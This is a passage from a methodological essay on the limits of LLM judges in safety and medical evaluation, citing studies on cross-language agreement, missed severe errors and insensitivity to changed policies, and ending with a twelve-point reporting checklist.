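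Rewording and translation can matter too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same replies in six languages. On replies about regulated advice and automated decisions, the model Command A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. Almost all of its verdicts were "safe", so they would have matched most of the time even if its few "unsafe" verdicts had fallen on different replies in each language.

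Missing rare, severe errors also barely lowers a judge's average accuracy. If 10 of the 1,918 sentences contained errors that could seriously hurt someone who believed them, a judge that passed all ten would lose only about half a percentage point. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing judges on known errors at every level of severity.

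Ghafouri (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* Ghafouri copied correct records of AI agents working with patients' files, planted one error in each copy and showed the copies to six open-weight judges. Under rules that no clinician had reviewed, 12 of the 416 errors were classed as most severe, such as a tenfold overdose. When the judges were given the full record and a general instruction, they missed 8% of the severe errors and wrongly flagged 8% of the correct records. The pooled miss rate doesn't show that MedGemma, a model tuned for medicine, was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

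A low miss rate can also come from strictness. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they missed 11% of the severe errors but flagged 56% of the correct records, and they were no better than chance at telling the two apart.

Twelve severe errors are too few to certify a judge. A judge that caught all 12 could still be missing up to 22% of such errors, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299.

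Replacing people with one judge also lets a single misunderstanding cause more errors. If one of the 475 crowd raters misunderstands a rule, the mistake affects at most 28 of the ratings in the analysis, whereas the same mistake by the only judge gives the wrong label to every sentence the rule covers.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found a systematic error of this kind in many of the 13 judges they tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They changed the safety policy in the instructions, for example by making any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe. On prompts in four languages, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but only about 5% did. At least 100 of every 1,000 prompts therefore kept a verdict that was wrong under the new policy.

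Measuring agreement with people under the usual policy would not reveal this error, because the judges agreed with them equally well when their instructions contained no policy. When the researchers called the two categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often. So the judges could follow the new rules but tended to rely on what they had learned about safety in training. A company whose policy differs from those of the large AI developers should test its judge on cases where the policies differ.

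Judges from different companies can also lean the same way. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash decide whether chatbots had been suitably cautious when a patient left out important details. The judges approved 66% to 84% of 50 replies. One independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%. Afrasyab, also a physician, rated the replies too, and the majority vote of the three approved 54%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, and three were also significantly more lenient than the majority vote. If the stricter standard is the right one, combining the four judges won't correct their leniency.

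### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims an AI judge outperforms human raters should:

1. State whether the judge predicts a panel, replaces a rater, is right more often or improves decisions.
2. Say whether each question has a right answer, and score matters of opinion against individual raters.
3. Describe who made the reference labels, how they settled disagreements and how often they are likely to be wrong.
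4. Score the judge and the humans against the same labels, and keep the humans' own votes out of those labels.
5. Report results for single raters, for panels of several sizes and, where possible, for experts. Say how many runs or models the judge combines.
6. Give sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and compare the two sides at the same false alarm rate.
7. Explain how abstentions and ties count, and apply the same rule to both sides.
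8. Show how many shared mistakes or wrong reference labels would erase the lead.
9. Have blinded adjudicators with better evidence settle a sample of the disagreements, and check some of the agreements too.
10. Choose thresholds and prompts on separate data, and give intervals that allow for the choice of raters as well as items.
11. Report severe errors separately, and test the judge on reworded replies, changed policies and outputs from other model families.
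12. Test whether the judge and people together do better than the judge alone.
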